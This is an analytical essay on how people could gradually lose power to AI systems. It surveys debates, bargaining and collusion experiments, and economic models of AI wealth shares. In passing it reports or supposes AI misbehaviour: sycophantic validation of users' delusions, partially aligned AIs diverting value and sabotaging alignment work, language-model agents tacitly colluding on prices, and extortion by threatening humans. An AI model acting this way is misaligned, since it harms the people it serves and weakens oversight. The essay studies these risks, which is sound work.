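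Davidson also doubts that competition would be strong enough to overcome the people at the top. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people run them. Their situation would resemble a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating in any single round, but all can do better over time by cooperating. They would have AIs to help them negotiate, and each would have a strong selfish reason not to end up powerless.

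Davidson then gives the strongest case against his own view. There might be 20 leading companies and several blocs of countries, so hundreds of officials and executives would have to agree. Rivals might refuse a good deal out of pride or hatred. One country's AI also could not easily check that another's would keep an agreement, because it would have to inspect the other's code and training data, and no country would allow that to an AI it had not already checked. Davidson finds this scenario coherent but unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that require human oversight to work only temporarily, because the incentive to evade them grows with their cost and countries that adopted them alone would fall behind.

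How far competition erodes human ownership also depends on the cost of policing competitors who ignore the rules. If policing costs nothing, the third premise is convincing about human workers and managers but much less convincing about human owners.

### Whether losses spread or provoke resistance

Governments regulate companies, voters choose governments, and writers criticise both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these links can spread harm as easily as they help a healthy part of society repair a failing one. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. A repair can also move the problem elsewhere. If AIs take people's jobs, the state can tax the AIs and pay everyone an income. That solves the economic problem, but people who once funded the state now depend on it, and a government that dislikes their opinions can threaten their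 income.

Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas spread from person to person, so an idea that ruins its holders tends to die out with them, but AIs could keep it going even if it harmed every human who believed it. An early example of a cultural pattern sustained partly by AIs is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and later models learned from those texts. Other companies' models could then reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting.

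Davidson accepts that culture would lose this safeguard, but expects people to stay in charge of culture as long as they have most of the money, because they choose what to watch and read. Kulveit thinks this reverses cause and effect, since culture shapes what people choose. People with very little money already influence political discussion in the United States through anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan. The worry about culture is more serious if people have also lost their economic power, so this premise depends partly on the others.

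Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the whole account on sociological grounds. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse but hardly any that would slow it down, and they portray citizens as onlookers. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have gone on strike to demand rules on AI. Many of those who now stand to lose their jobs are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than farm labourers were.

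Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong traditions of worker protection and social security, while in China the Communist Party controls both companies and public debate. Neither is likely to follow the United States' path, so disempowerment may vary between countries and may not be worldwide.

This gap in the account is serious but does not refute it. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, and they faced an army of human soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues do briefly discuss revolt, and they expect AI police to make it ineffective. Which of them is right probably depends on timing. Resistance is most likely to work while strikes still do economic damage and soldiers can still refuse orders, so people would have to recognise the problem before AIs had replaced most of them. Differences between countries help only if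 the countries that protect people can hold their own against those that do not.

### Whom an aligned AI obeys

Davidson concludes that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AIs or leave a few people in charge of everyone else. Davidson guesses that a world in which alignment works and everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

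Kulveit thinks that whether gradual disempowerment requires misaligned AIs depends on what "aligned" means. It does if an aligned AI is one that carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. But people commonly call an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything terrible. Kulveit believes that people could lose their influence even if every AI met this weaker standard.

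Companies and governments will deploy most AIs, and these AIs will serve the institution rather than any person in it. If a government's AIs serve the state as such, Kulveit thinks presidents and ministers will end up approving whatever the AIs propose, and no human will have much real power. If the AIs serve the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight such a large change. Kulveit also doubts that a few dozen people control large states and companies today, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it.

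Davidson asks why officials would not foresee this and change the AIs' goals. And if an AI really served the state, why would it not pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its citizens? The answer is probably that those aims conflict with one another, since they also include a balanced budget, a strong army and a growing economy. Citizens now help to settle these conflicts by voting and protesting. An obedient AI would instead follow its instructions, and if they were vague, it might favour whichever aim was easiest to measure.

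The two disagree less about what would happen to most people than about what would happen to the elite. Davidson accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence as their labour loses its value, even if nobody stages a coup or breaks the law. The human share of the economy could then stay near 100%, since human owners would choose how to use all of it, while most people depended on the goodwill of those few owners. Whether the owners were human would matter little to most people, unless human owners turned out to be kinder than AIs.

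Davidson also imagines a case between obedience and revolt, in which AIs never seek power but are only partially aligned. People have to use them to keep up with rivals, and the AIs return a little value to their users while diverting more than 99% to worthless aims of their own. People might still live quite well on what is left. Davidson doubts that this would last. Companies would set millions of AIs to work on alignment, and if those AIs were fairly well aligned, each improvement would make the next one easier. If they were badly aligned, they might sabotage the work, which leads back to the familiar danger of AIs that seek power.

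### Whether obedient AIs would warn people in time

A gradual danger leaves time to react, and people with obedient AIs can ask them what is coming. Davidson therefore thinks much of the work on this problem can wait until the problem appears. Company directors about to hand over control could ask an honest AI whether they will regret it, and it would be strange if none of them asked.

People debating the paper online have given several reasons why the warning might fail. People may not want it. Hugo Chávez, as president of Venezuela, could have consulted any economist in the world about price controls, and he imposed them anyway. An AI might also give a warning but refuse to help, if its operator had told it never to assist with radical changes to the government. A warning also does not end an arms race, because two countries may both know that racing will make them lose control of their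 AIs, but neither can safely stop unless it trusts the other to stop too.

Companies may not sell honest AIs. Davidson raises the worry that customers might prefer AIs that flatter them, and that developers might drop products whose warnings make the industry look bad. But Davidson thinks the market is unlikely to penalize honesty so heavily. AIs have to be accurate wherever people can check their answers, and this honesty may carry over to questions that people cannot check. A company's own staff would also want honest answers.

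Warnings would probably work best against a danger that would kill the people who heard them. They would work less well against a slow loss of influence, because a leader could reasonably expect to stay rich for life and leave the problem to someone else.

### Evidence from chatbot conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide some evidence about how people use AI advice now. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower someone by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements with the AI's, or leading them to act against their own values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a second rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one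 level of a human's.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a person had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it | 0.048% |
| Signs that a person had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
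| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

In the severe cases, Claude confirmed people's beliefs that they were prophets or that intelligence agencies were stalking them. Other people sent their partners messages from Claude word for word, and some regretted it at once. The rates are low, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% of them would be about 76,000.

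The findings on approval are the most relevant to whether people would want honest AIs. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the researchers do not know why, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. If developers train AIs on such approval, the AIs may learn to tell people what they want to hear. These findings support the worry about flattering AIs, but only for personal advice.

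Most of the figures measure a conversation's potential to harm someone rather than actual harm. The researchers saw single conversations with one company's chatbot, so they could not follow a person over months. People who regret taking advice may also never return to report it. The true rate of harm could therefore be higher. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment.

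The study reveals little about economic control because it does not measure who makes decisions in companies or who receives the profits. Sharma and colleagues do suggest that people will compete with teams of people and AIs before they compete with independent AIs. If the people in those teams let the AI's values replace their own, and the teams still win, more and more economic work will reflect values that nobody chose. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and had some of the lowest rates of disempowerment, even though programmers were handing paid work to an AI. Under the study's definitions, an owner who gladly let Claude run a whole factory would not count as disempowered if the owner understood the situation and approved of the results.

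## Bargains between AIs that favour humans and AIs that do not

Suppose only some of the AIs running an economy favour humans, and no AI can dictate to the rest. Fighting over the economy would be wasteful, so the AIs have a strong reason to make a deal. How much people get then depends on how well the AIs that favour them bargain, and on how much of their gains those AIs pass on.

### Dividing what a war would destroy

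Suppose the economy produces 100 units of output. A group of AIs that favours humans holds 20% of the power, and a group that gives humans no weight holds 80%. A war would destroy half the output, and the groups would divide the rest in proportion to their power, so the first would get 10 units and the second 40. These amounts are the disagreement point, which is what each group gets without a deal. A deal saves the 50 units that a war would destroy, so both groups gain from any split that gives the first more than 10 and the second more than 40.

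Many splits meet that condition. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that reasonable bargainers would choose the one with the largest product of gains. If the human-favourable group gets x, its gain is x − 10 and the other group's gain is (100 − x) − 40, so they maximise

(x − 10)(60 − x).

The product is largest at x = 35, halfway between 10 and 60. The groups get 35 and 65, and each gains 25.

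This equal split of the gain may give the weaker group too much, because a stronger group can often wait longer or push harder. A common variant gives each group a bargaining weight. If the weights equal the groups' power, the groups maximise (x − 10)^0.2 × (60 − x)^0.8. The weaker group then gets only a fifth of the gain, which leaves it with 20 and the stronger group with 80.

If the human-favourable group gives people a tenth of its share, they receive 3.5 units under the equal split and 2 under the split by power. People with no power of their own take no part in the bargain, so they get only what their allies pass on. Having a little power themselves would help them more than having a generous ally. If people held 5 of the 20 points of power, a split by power would give them 5 units directly plus a tenth of their allies' 15, or 6.5 in total.

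Under the equal split, the weaker side gets more when war would be more destructive, because the stronger side has more to lose. If a war would destroy 90% of output, fighting would leave the two sides with 2 and 8, and the equal split would give them 47 and 53. The split by power stays at 20 and 80 however destructive the war would be.

Caution weakens a bargainer's position. So far we have assumed that an extra unit of output is worth the same to a side however much it already has, but an AI that mainly wants people to survive would be especially averse to losing everything. Suppose the war would leave a single winner, the human-favourable group has a 20% chance of winning, and the group values output at the square root of the amount. Its value from fighting is then 0.2 × √50, or about 1.4, and Nash's rule maximises (√x − 1.4)(60 − x). The group gets about 24.7 instead of 35, and people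 get about 2.5.

### Three AIs and no stable deal

When there are more than two AIs, some of them can make a deal that leaves the others out. Suppose three AIs hold 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 of the power, and only the third favours humans. Any group with more than half the power can divide the 100 units however it likes, so any two of the AIs can decide the division without the other.

The Shapley–Shubik index measures each AI's voting power as the share of possible joining orders in which its arrival gives the coalition a majority. Three AIs can join one at a time in six orders, and here the second to arrive always creates the majority. Each AI arrives second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of 1/3. The human-favourable AI therefore has as much voting power with 0.25 as its rival has with 0.40. It would gain no voting power by growing from 0.25 to 0.45 as long as each rival stayed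 below half, but above 0.50 it could decide everything alone.

No division of the output is stable. If the first two AIs agree to take 50 each, the third can offer the second AI 60 and keep 40. The first AI, now with nothing, can then offer the third AI 50, and so on. Any pair can seize all 100 units, so a stable division would have to give every pair at least 100. There are three pairs and each AI belongs to two of them, so the three shares would have to total at least 150, which is more than the 100 units available.

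In practice, some pair of AIs would probably find a way to make a binding agreement. If every pair is equally likely and splits the output evenly, the human-favourable AI gets 50 units two-thirds of the time and nothing otherwise, so people get either 5 units or none. The AI's average of 33 is close to the 35 it gets in the two-sided bargain, but people would starve if it were left out.

The AI that favours humans would be more likely to be excluded if it asked its partner to help provide for people. If it provides for them out of its own half, it is as good a partner as any other. If it insists that the first 10 units go to people, its partner gets 45 instead of 50, so the other two AIs will prefer each other. Requiring all three AIs to consent would protect it better, because it could veto any deal and the others would have to offer it something.

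### Trade between different goals

These examples treat output as a single good that every AI wants equally. AIs with different goals may want different things, in which case both sides can get most of what they want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, explores this for groups with different moral views. In one example, a majority wants a future that most people today would recognise as very good, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted.

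The argument also applies to AIs. Suppose a human-favourable group wants Earth to stay a good place for people, and its rival wants to build as many computers as possible, no matter where. If Earth makes up 1 of the 100 units, the group can claim it even under the split by power and still have 19 units left. The groups might also have different preferences about timing or risk. One might want resources soon, for the sake of people alive now, while the other is willing to wait a million years. Sometimes the same resources can serve two goals. In an example from Forethought, people who care only about bliss agree with people who care mainly about wisdom to create a society that has both.

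The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* compares compromise between groups with different values to a fight for total control. A group with a 20% chance of winning the fight would get, on average, 20% of what it wants. Unless the two sides' values are complete opposites, a compromise can usually give each side more than it would get on average by fighting.

There is much less to trade when both sides value every extra unit of resources as much as the last. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods. They have less to offer each other than either could offer Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. An AI that wants as many happy people as possible and an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would both want every star. The first would probably end up with little more than its share of power.

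People alive today might do better with an AI ally whose goals are modest than with one whose goals are ambitious. Looking after eight billion people would take a small share of resources, so a modest ally's rivals would lose little by agreeing to it. Forethought recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to the moral views that are easiest to satisfy. But it also expects great wealth to shift attention towards the desires that are slowest to be satisfied, so goals that start out modest may become more ambitious.

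Forethought is fairly hopeful that advanced AI would make deals easier. AI could help parties find and negotiate them and could write contracts that nobody can break, although whether a bargain would last is a separate problem. Concentrated power would be an obstacle, because fewer views would be represented in the bargaining. Majority rule would be another, since a majority could ban something it cares little about but a minority values highly.

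MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. The essay's arguments about moral agreement and trade raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. The estimate concerns the value of the future as a whole rather than human welfare, so a future in which everyone on Earth lived very well could still fall far short if most of the universe went to waste.

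### Threats against people

Rivals can hurt an AI that cares about people by harming those people. Suppose the indifferent group in the first example threatens to poison the water supply if there is no deal. It would lose 2 units by carrying out the threat, and the human-favourable group would give up 20 units to prevent it. The disagreement point is now 10 − 20 = −10 for the human-favourable group and 40 − 2 = 38 for its rival. A deal gains them 72 units in total, and splitting that gain equally leaves the human-favourable group with 26 and its rival with 74.

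Even though nobody carries out the threat, it lowers the human-favourable group's result from 35 to 26, and people get 2.6 instead of 3.5. The more the group cares about people, the more it loses, and if it would give up 72 units to prevent the harm, it ends up with nothing. An AI that did not care about people would have kept its 35, because nobody could extort it in this way.

People could therefore be worse off with an AI ally than without one. If no AI cared about them, the indifferent group would have no reason to spend 2 units on poisoning their water, though it might still take their land. But even without AI allies, people can be threatened directly for as long as they own anything worth extorting, because they care about their own lives.

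The obvious defence is never to give in. If the indifferent group is certain that its rival will refuse, the threat loses it 2 units and gains it nothing. This defence can fail if the indifferent group doubts the refusal or has committed itself to carrying out the threat. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that some groups might modify themselves so that they would carry out their threats. If both sides have bound themselves, the threat is carried out and people are harmed.

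In the longer essay, Forethought argues that even a few threats carried out could outweigh a great deal of good, because some harms take far fewer resources to cause than any benefit that would make up for them. Those with the best values may also be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to others who will. A legal system that banned threats would help, but Forethought doubts that every side would agree to one or that it would be stable. There is little public research on the problem, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

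### Competition for a person's choice

Rivalry between AIs can benefit people if people still make the final choice. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AIs about which drug to prescribe. Each AI's goals are to help the patient get better and to sell the drugs of the company that paid for it, so none is well aligned with the doctor. But each drug has only one manufacturer, so if every manufacturer has an AI, the AIs' biases cancel out on average.

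In the general model, a user must choose an action a without knowing the state of the world y. Her utility is u(a, y), and the AIs have utilities U₁(a, y) to U_k(a, y), all between 0 and 1. Collina and colleagues assume approximate market alignment: there are weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

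for every action and state. In other words, some weighted mix of the AIs' goals comes within ε of the user's. Each AI first commits to a way of answering questions, much as a company fixes a model before releasing it. The user sees what they have committed to, talks to them and acts on what she learns.

Their first theorem is that in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no AI could do better by changing only its own way of answering, the user's expected utility is at least

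U* − 2ε,

where U* is what she would get from a single, perfectly aligned AI. The theorem needs one further condition: if any one AI switched to answering as a perfectly aligned AI would, she would act in the same way whichever AI it was. This holds if such answers would lead her to the best action, given everything that she and the AIs know.

To prove this, suppose one AI switches to the perfectly aligned way of answering. The user can ignore the others and listen to it, so she gets at least U*. In equilibrium no AI gains by switching, and the outcome is the same whichever AI switches, so a switch cannot raise the weighted average of their utilities. This average differs from the user's utility by at most ε, apart from the constant, so her utility in equilibrium is at most 2ε below U*.

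Collina and colleagues prove the same bound without the further condition for a user who tests all the AIs and then picks the one that serves her best. An AI can then win her over only by offering her more than its rivals do. They also show that this competition matters by constructing an example in which two AIs satisfy market alignment but ignore each other, and the user does worse than she could.

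Market alignment is easier to achieve with more AIs, provided that their errors are independent and average out to zero. With 10 possible actions and 100 states, the paper's formula implies that about 2,440 such AIs are enough to be 99% sure that ε is at most 0.05. However, companies often train their models on similar data, so the errors may not be independent. For example, if every AI's understanding of human welfare omits clean water, any combination of their goals will omit it too.

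To test how well a mix works in practice, Collina and colleagues gave one language model 100 variants of a prompt and had each variant judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and rate films. They compared the ethical scores with those of the original prompt and the film ratings with average human ratings. The best mix with non-negative weights had 52% less error than the best single variant on ethics and 75% less on films. A simple average did worse than the best single variant on films, so the weights matter. In small simulated games with up to six AIs, the user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and adding a second AI usually helped her a lot.

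The result assumes that the user draws the right conclusions from everything the AIs tell her. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding assumption, and add that real users do not all want the same thing.

The proof also fails if the AIs choose the action instead of the user. It assumes that she acts on good advice, but honest advice may not affect a choice the AIs make. Suppose five AIs each have a project worth 1 to themselves and 0 to the others, while clean air is worth 0.9 to each of them. If people's utility is the plain average of the AIs' utilities, market alignment is perfect, with ε = 0. Each project is then worth 0.2 to people and clean air is worth 0.9, so people would choose clean air. If one of the AIs chooses, it picks its own project, and people get 0.2.

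The AIs might still choose clean air if they had to bargain over it, but the outcome would depend on their relative power, whereas the theorem allows whatever weights best match people's goals. Suppose the human-favourable group in the first example cared only about people. Market alignment would again be perfect, because all the weight could go on that group. If people made the final choice, they could have all 100 units. If the AIs made it by bargaining, people would get 35 or 20.

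### When one side has the better agent

Nash's equal split assumes that both sides bargain equally well. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when they do not. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings on their behalf. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what price, and each had a $100 budget. The agents then advertised and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. In the run after which people exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

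The company ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra deals completed by people with Opus | About 2 per person |
| Extra price when Opus sold the same item | $2.68 |
| Saving when Opus bought the same item | $2.45 |
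| Average price, Opus selling to Opus | $18.63 |
| Average price, Opus selling to Haiku | $24.18 |
| Average price across all runs | $20.05 |

In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, people rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed runs, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices, so tough instructions did not make up for a weak agent.

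The experiment was a small pilot among colleagues who all started with the same budget. In a real market, richer people could pay for better agents, which would tend to widen the gap between rich and poor. The agents were also all trying to serve the people they represented. The experiment therefore supports the narrow but worrying conclusion that people can lose out to a better bargainer even when their own agent is loyal, and that they may be quite satisfied with the result.

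### Whom AIs choose to deal with

An AI also has to choose whom to trade with, and it may prefer other AIs without meaning to. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between two products, scientific papers or films. Both descriptions were of the same item, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because some models tended to pick the first option.

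A preference for a model's description might just mean that it was better written, so Laurito and colleagues asked 13 research assistants to make some of the same choices without knowing who wrote each description.

| Text and the model that wrote it | How often models chose the model's text | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
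| Film summaries, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Product descriptions, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Film summaries, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap is large for products, modest for papers and absent for films described by GPT-3.5. The models are now old and only six people judged each kind of text, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems. The models may have been reacting to signs of a writer's background, such as nationality or class, rather than to human writing as such.

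Laurito and colleagues describe two ways this bias could harm people. If AIs remain assistants, people may have to pay for an AI to write their advertisements and applications, in effect an entry fee to the market. If AIs trade on their own account, they might gradually stop dealing with people directly. Human sellers could then lose their income even if no AI had a goal that conflicted with theirs. People with access to a good AI could probably avoid the bias by letting it write for them, so the poorest would be the most exposed.

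### When AIs stop competing

AIs that sell things to people may also profit more by keeping prices high than by competing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two language models set prices for rival firms. They told each model to maximise its long-run profit but did not mention cooperation, and the models could communicate only through their prices. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. The researchers then reset some of the experiments and inserted a line of reasoning about avoiding price wars. This made the models set substantially higher prices, so such reasoning seems to be part of the cause. The 2026 version of the paper reports similar behaviour with the newer GPT-5.2.

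Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, measured how far prices rise and what brings them down.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient AIs | 22% |
| Three patient AIs | 36% |
| Four patient AIs | 11% |
| Five patient AIs | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted AI | 10% |
| One AI with more market data than the other | 7% |
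| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

If every price rose by 22% and incomes stayed the same, people could buy about 18% less. Having more sellers eventually helped, as did differences in patience or information, but a difference in size did not because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

Mixing models from different companies does not reliably restore competition. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested four inexpensive models in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers ran the same model, Claude captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none, but only because its prices drifted above what a monopolist would charge and drove customers away. On average, mixed markets were no less collusive than uniform ones. Only the market with one seller running each model was significantly less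 collusive than the average uniform market.

Gemini made the profits in Lee's mixed markets possible by opening with the highest price and holding it, but the profits went to DeepSeek and Claude, which charged slightly less and took more of the customers. A human-favourable AI might face a similar problem if it alone paid for something that benefited every AI, such as a stable climate. The analogy is loose because Gemini's high price was meant only to make money.

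How a company sets up its AI also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer and most standard pricing programs end up charging close to cost. Language models that saw their rivals' past prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. Models that saw only summaries of their own results, and updated their pricing plan every 25 periods, drove prices towards cost. A regulator could therefore reduce collusion by limiting what pricing AIs can see, without changing their goals.

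These experiments all used simulated markets and AIs that pursued only profit. They show that AIs can cooperate against customers without an agreement or a shared goal, which weakens the hope that competition alone would protect people. The same ability might help AIs that favour humans act together. The effect of collusion on the human share also depends on who receives the profits. If people own the colluding firms and control the payouts, higher prices move money from customers to shareholders, and the total human share need not fall.

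## Whether AIs that favour humans keep their share over time

A bargain between AIs sets only their initial shares of the economy. A group that favours humans could start with 35% and own most of the economy a century later, or almost none of it, because small differences in growth rates compound. How much people receive and how well the group can protect them both depend on its wealth at the time.

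### Copying a rival's strategy

On the most optimistic view, AIs that favour humans keep the share they start with. This view rests on the claim in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) that whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain influence over the distant future, people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. The claim applies to flexible influence, which people can decide later how to use.

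If one misaligned AI owns 1% of all wealth and AIs that favour humans own the rest, the latter can divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the misaligned AI and each following its strategy. The hundred groups then differ only in what they will eventually do with their wealth, so each can expect to end up with 1% of the total. The AIs that favour humans can therefore expect to keep 99%. By the same reasoning, they could expect to keep 20% if they started with 20%, so the starting share would be decisive. Christiano takes this argument from Jessica Taylor.

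Christiano also lists exceptions. One is that people are fragile, so a rival can gain by threatening them or by letting its factories heat the planet. A group that protects people cannot do the same to a rival that has nobody equally fragile to protect.

Aligned AIs may also be worse at some tasks, perhaps because developers can train an AI to win contracts but not to win them only in ways people would accept. Even a small disadvantage compounds over time. If two groups start equally rich and one earns 29% a year while the other earns 30%, the group earning less has 32% of their combined wealth after one century and 2% after five.

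In the comments on the post, Wei Dai argues that some of this handicap comes from obedience. An AI that defers to its user also defers to the user's mistakes, including the common mistake of failing to understand a subtle plan. Christiano replies that the user doesn't need to understand every plan, and that it is enough to ask the AI to make money and keep the user in control of the company and its profits. Dai objects that Christiano's earlier case for the safety of such AIs relied on much narrower requests, such as scheduling an appointment. The objection has some merit, because a narrow request is easier to check but leaves the AI less room to compete.

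Dai and Christiano also discuss people's lack of interest in the distant future. Christiano thinks this gives AIs that do care about it a one-time gain, after which shares stay constant. Dai answers that a one-time loss could still be most of the possible loss. Christiano shares a related worry that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

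### What generosity costs

A group of AIs that favours humans can copy its rival's investment strategy only until it spends something on people. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and both earn 30% a year on what they invest. At the start of each year, the generous group spends 2% of its wealth on people, while its rival reinvests everything. The generous group's wealth grows by a factor of 1.30 × 0.98 = 1.274 a year, so after t years it has 0.98^t times as much as its rival.

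| Year | Generous group's share of all wealth | Its yearly spending on people (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 25 | 38% | 426 |
| 50 | 27% | 181,000 |
| 100 | 12% | 33 billion |
| 500 | 0.004% | About 4 × 10⁵² |

People get richer every year while their allies become insignificant. The allies' share falls at the same speed whatever the return on wealth, as long as both groups earn the same return. But spending on people grows only if that return is above about 2.04% a year. At 1%, people would get a little less every year.

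The last row is physically impossible, since 10⁵² is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. If energy use grew as fast as wealth, at 30% a year, it would reach the entire output of the Sun in about 117 years. By then, the generous group would have about 9% of all wealth.

The group could instead save first and spend later. If it spends nothing for 50 years, it still has half of all wealth at the end. From then on, its 2% buys 2.7 times as much for people as it would have if the group had been spending all along. But most of today's adults would be dead before the first payment. There is also no obvious time to stop saving, because at a 30% return, waiting one more year always makes the payments 30% larger, and a group that waits every year for this reason never pays anyone.

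The generous group falls so far behind because it spends a fixed percentage of its wealth, so its payments grow as fast as its wealth does. A better way to postpone spending would be to start with the same payment and raise it more slowly.

| How payments change after the first year | Generous group's share of all wealth in the long run |
|---|---|
| They stay the same | 47.7% |
| They grow 10% a year | 46.5% |
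| They grow 20% a year | 42.5% |
| They stay at 2% of the group's wealth | Falls towards zero |
| They grow 30% a year | Zero, because the money runs out after 50 payments |

If payments to people grow 20% a year, for example, all future payments together are worth 26% of the group's initial wealth. The group could set that sum aside at the start and reinvest the other 74% just as its rival does. After a century, people would still get about 80 million times as much as at the start. The group can therefore be generous and keep a lasting share if its payments to people grow at a rate below the return on wealth. The same applies to the cost of keeping Earth habitable, which would take up a shrinking part of a growing budget.

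### Which investors survive

Economists have studied a similar problem among investors, who also differ in how much they spend. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley examined the old idea that markets favour people with accurate beliefs, because those who judge badly lose money to those who judge well. They found that in certain markets, only patience and beliefs determine which investors survive.

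*The Market Organism* (2006), a conference draft by Blume and Easley, gives each investor i a survival index:

s_i = log β_i − Σ ρ(s) log(ρ(s) / ρ_i(s))

Here β_i is the investor's discount factor, ρ(s) is the true probability of event s, and ρ_i(s) is the probability the investor gives it. The sum is zero if the investor's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. If an investor's index is below the highest in the market, its consumption eventually falls to zero. Attitudes to risk don't change this result, provided that every investor values the first small amount of consumption enough.

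An investor with log utility spends a fraction 1 − β of its wealth each period and invests the rest. The generous group therefore behaves like an investor with β = 0.98. If its rival has equally accurate beliefs and a β of 0.999, the generous group's share of wealth shrinks toward zero.

Better judgement could save it. Imagine that the rival spends nothing but believes that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time, and invests accordingly every year. The sum in its index is

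0.5 log(0.5 / 0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5 / 0.4) ≈ 0.0204,

while log 0.98 is about −0.0202. The mistake sets the rival back slightly more than giving away 2% of its wealth would. Between AIs of similar ability, though, there may be no such difference in judgement, and then patience decides.

Blume and Easley's result depends on several conditions. Markets must be complete, meaning that investors can trade a claim on every possible event. In the published paper, Blume and Easley find that the result can fail when markets are incomplete. Total output must also have an upper limit. They note in the draft that the conclusions still hold if this limit rises slowly but may fail if it rises too fast, so the theorem may not apply to an economy growing at 30% a year. Investors must also honour their contracts, which a powerful AI might not do.

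The theorem is more worrying for people after growth has ended, because they can then lose welfare as well as share, even without theft or war. If output is constant and a very patient rival with a β of 0.999 owns nearly everything, the interest rate is about 0.1% a year. A group that keeps spending 2% of its wealth each year must then sell assets to its rival, so its wealth shrinks by about 1.9% a year and people's consumption falls by 85% each century.

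### Whether competition wears good values away

An AI can fall behind by giving money to people, but also in other ways. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) argues that competition could remove nearly everything people value, even if civilisation kept growing richer and more complex.

Bostrom imagines a world of uploads, people whose minds run as software. An upload can rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then modules for language and for decisions about its own life. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves lose business to those that don't. Eventually the economy may be immensely productive but consist only of efficient modules, with no conscious mind to enjoy what it produces.

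In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy jokes, music and friendship because these tastes helped their ancestors, or at least did not hold them back too much, but the same tastes may not help in future. Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a way to display quality to mates and rivals, as the peacock's tail does. Part of his reason is that software can reproduce by copying, and an auditor can check its quality with less effort than it would take to prove it by dancing.

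Copying also threatens any promise to support everyone. Uploads might double their numbers in days, and a programme that guaranteed each one an income would go bankrupt even if the economy grew extremely fast. A coalition that favoured humans would have to limit the number of people it supported or the amount it gave each person.

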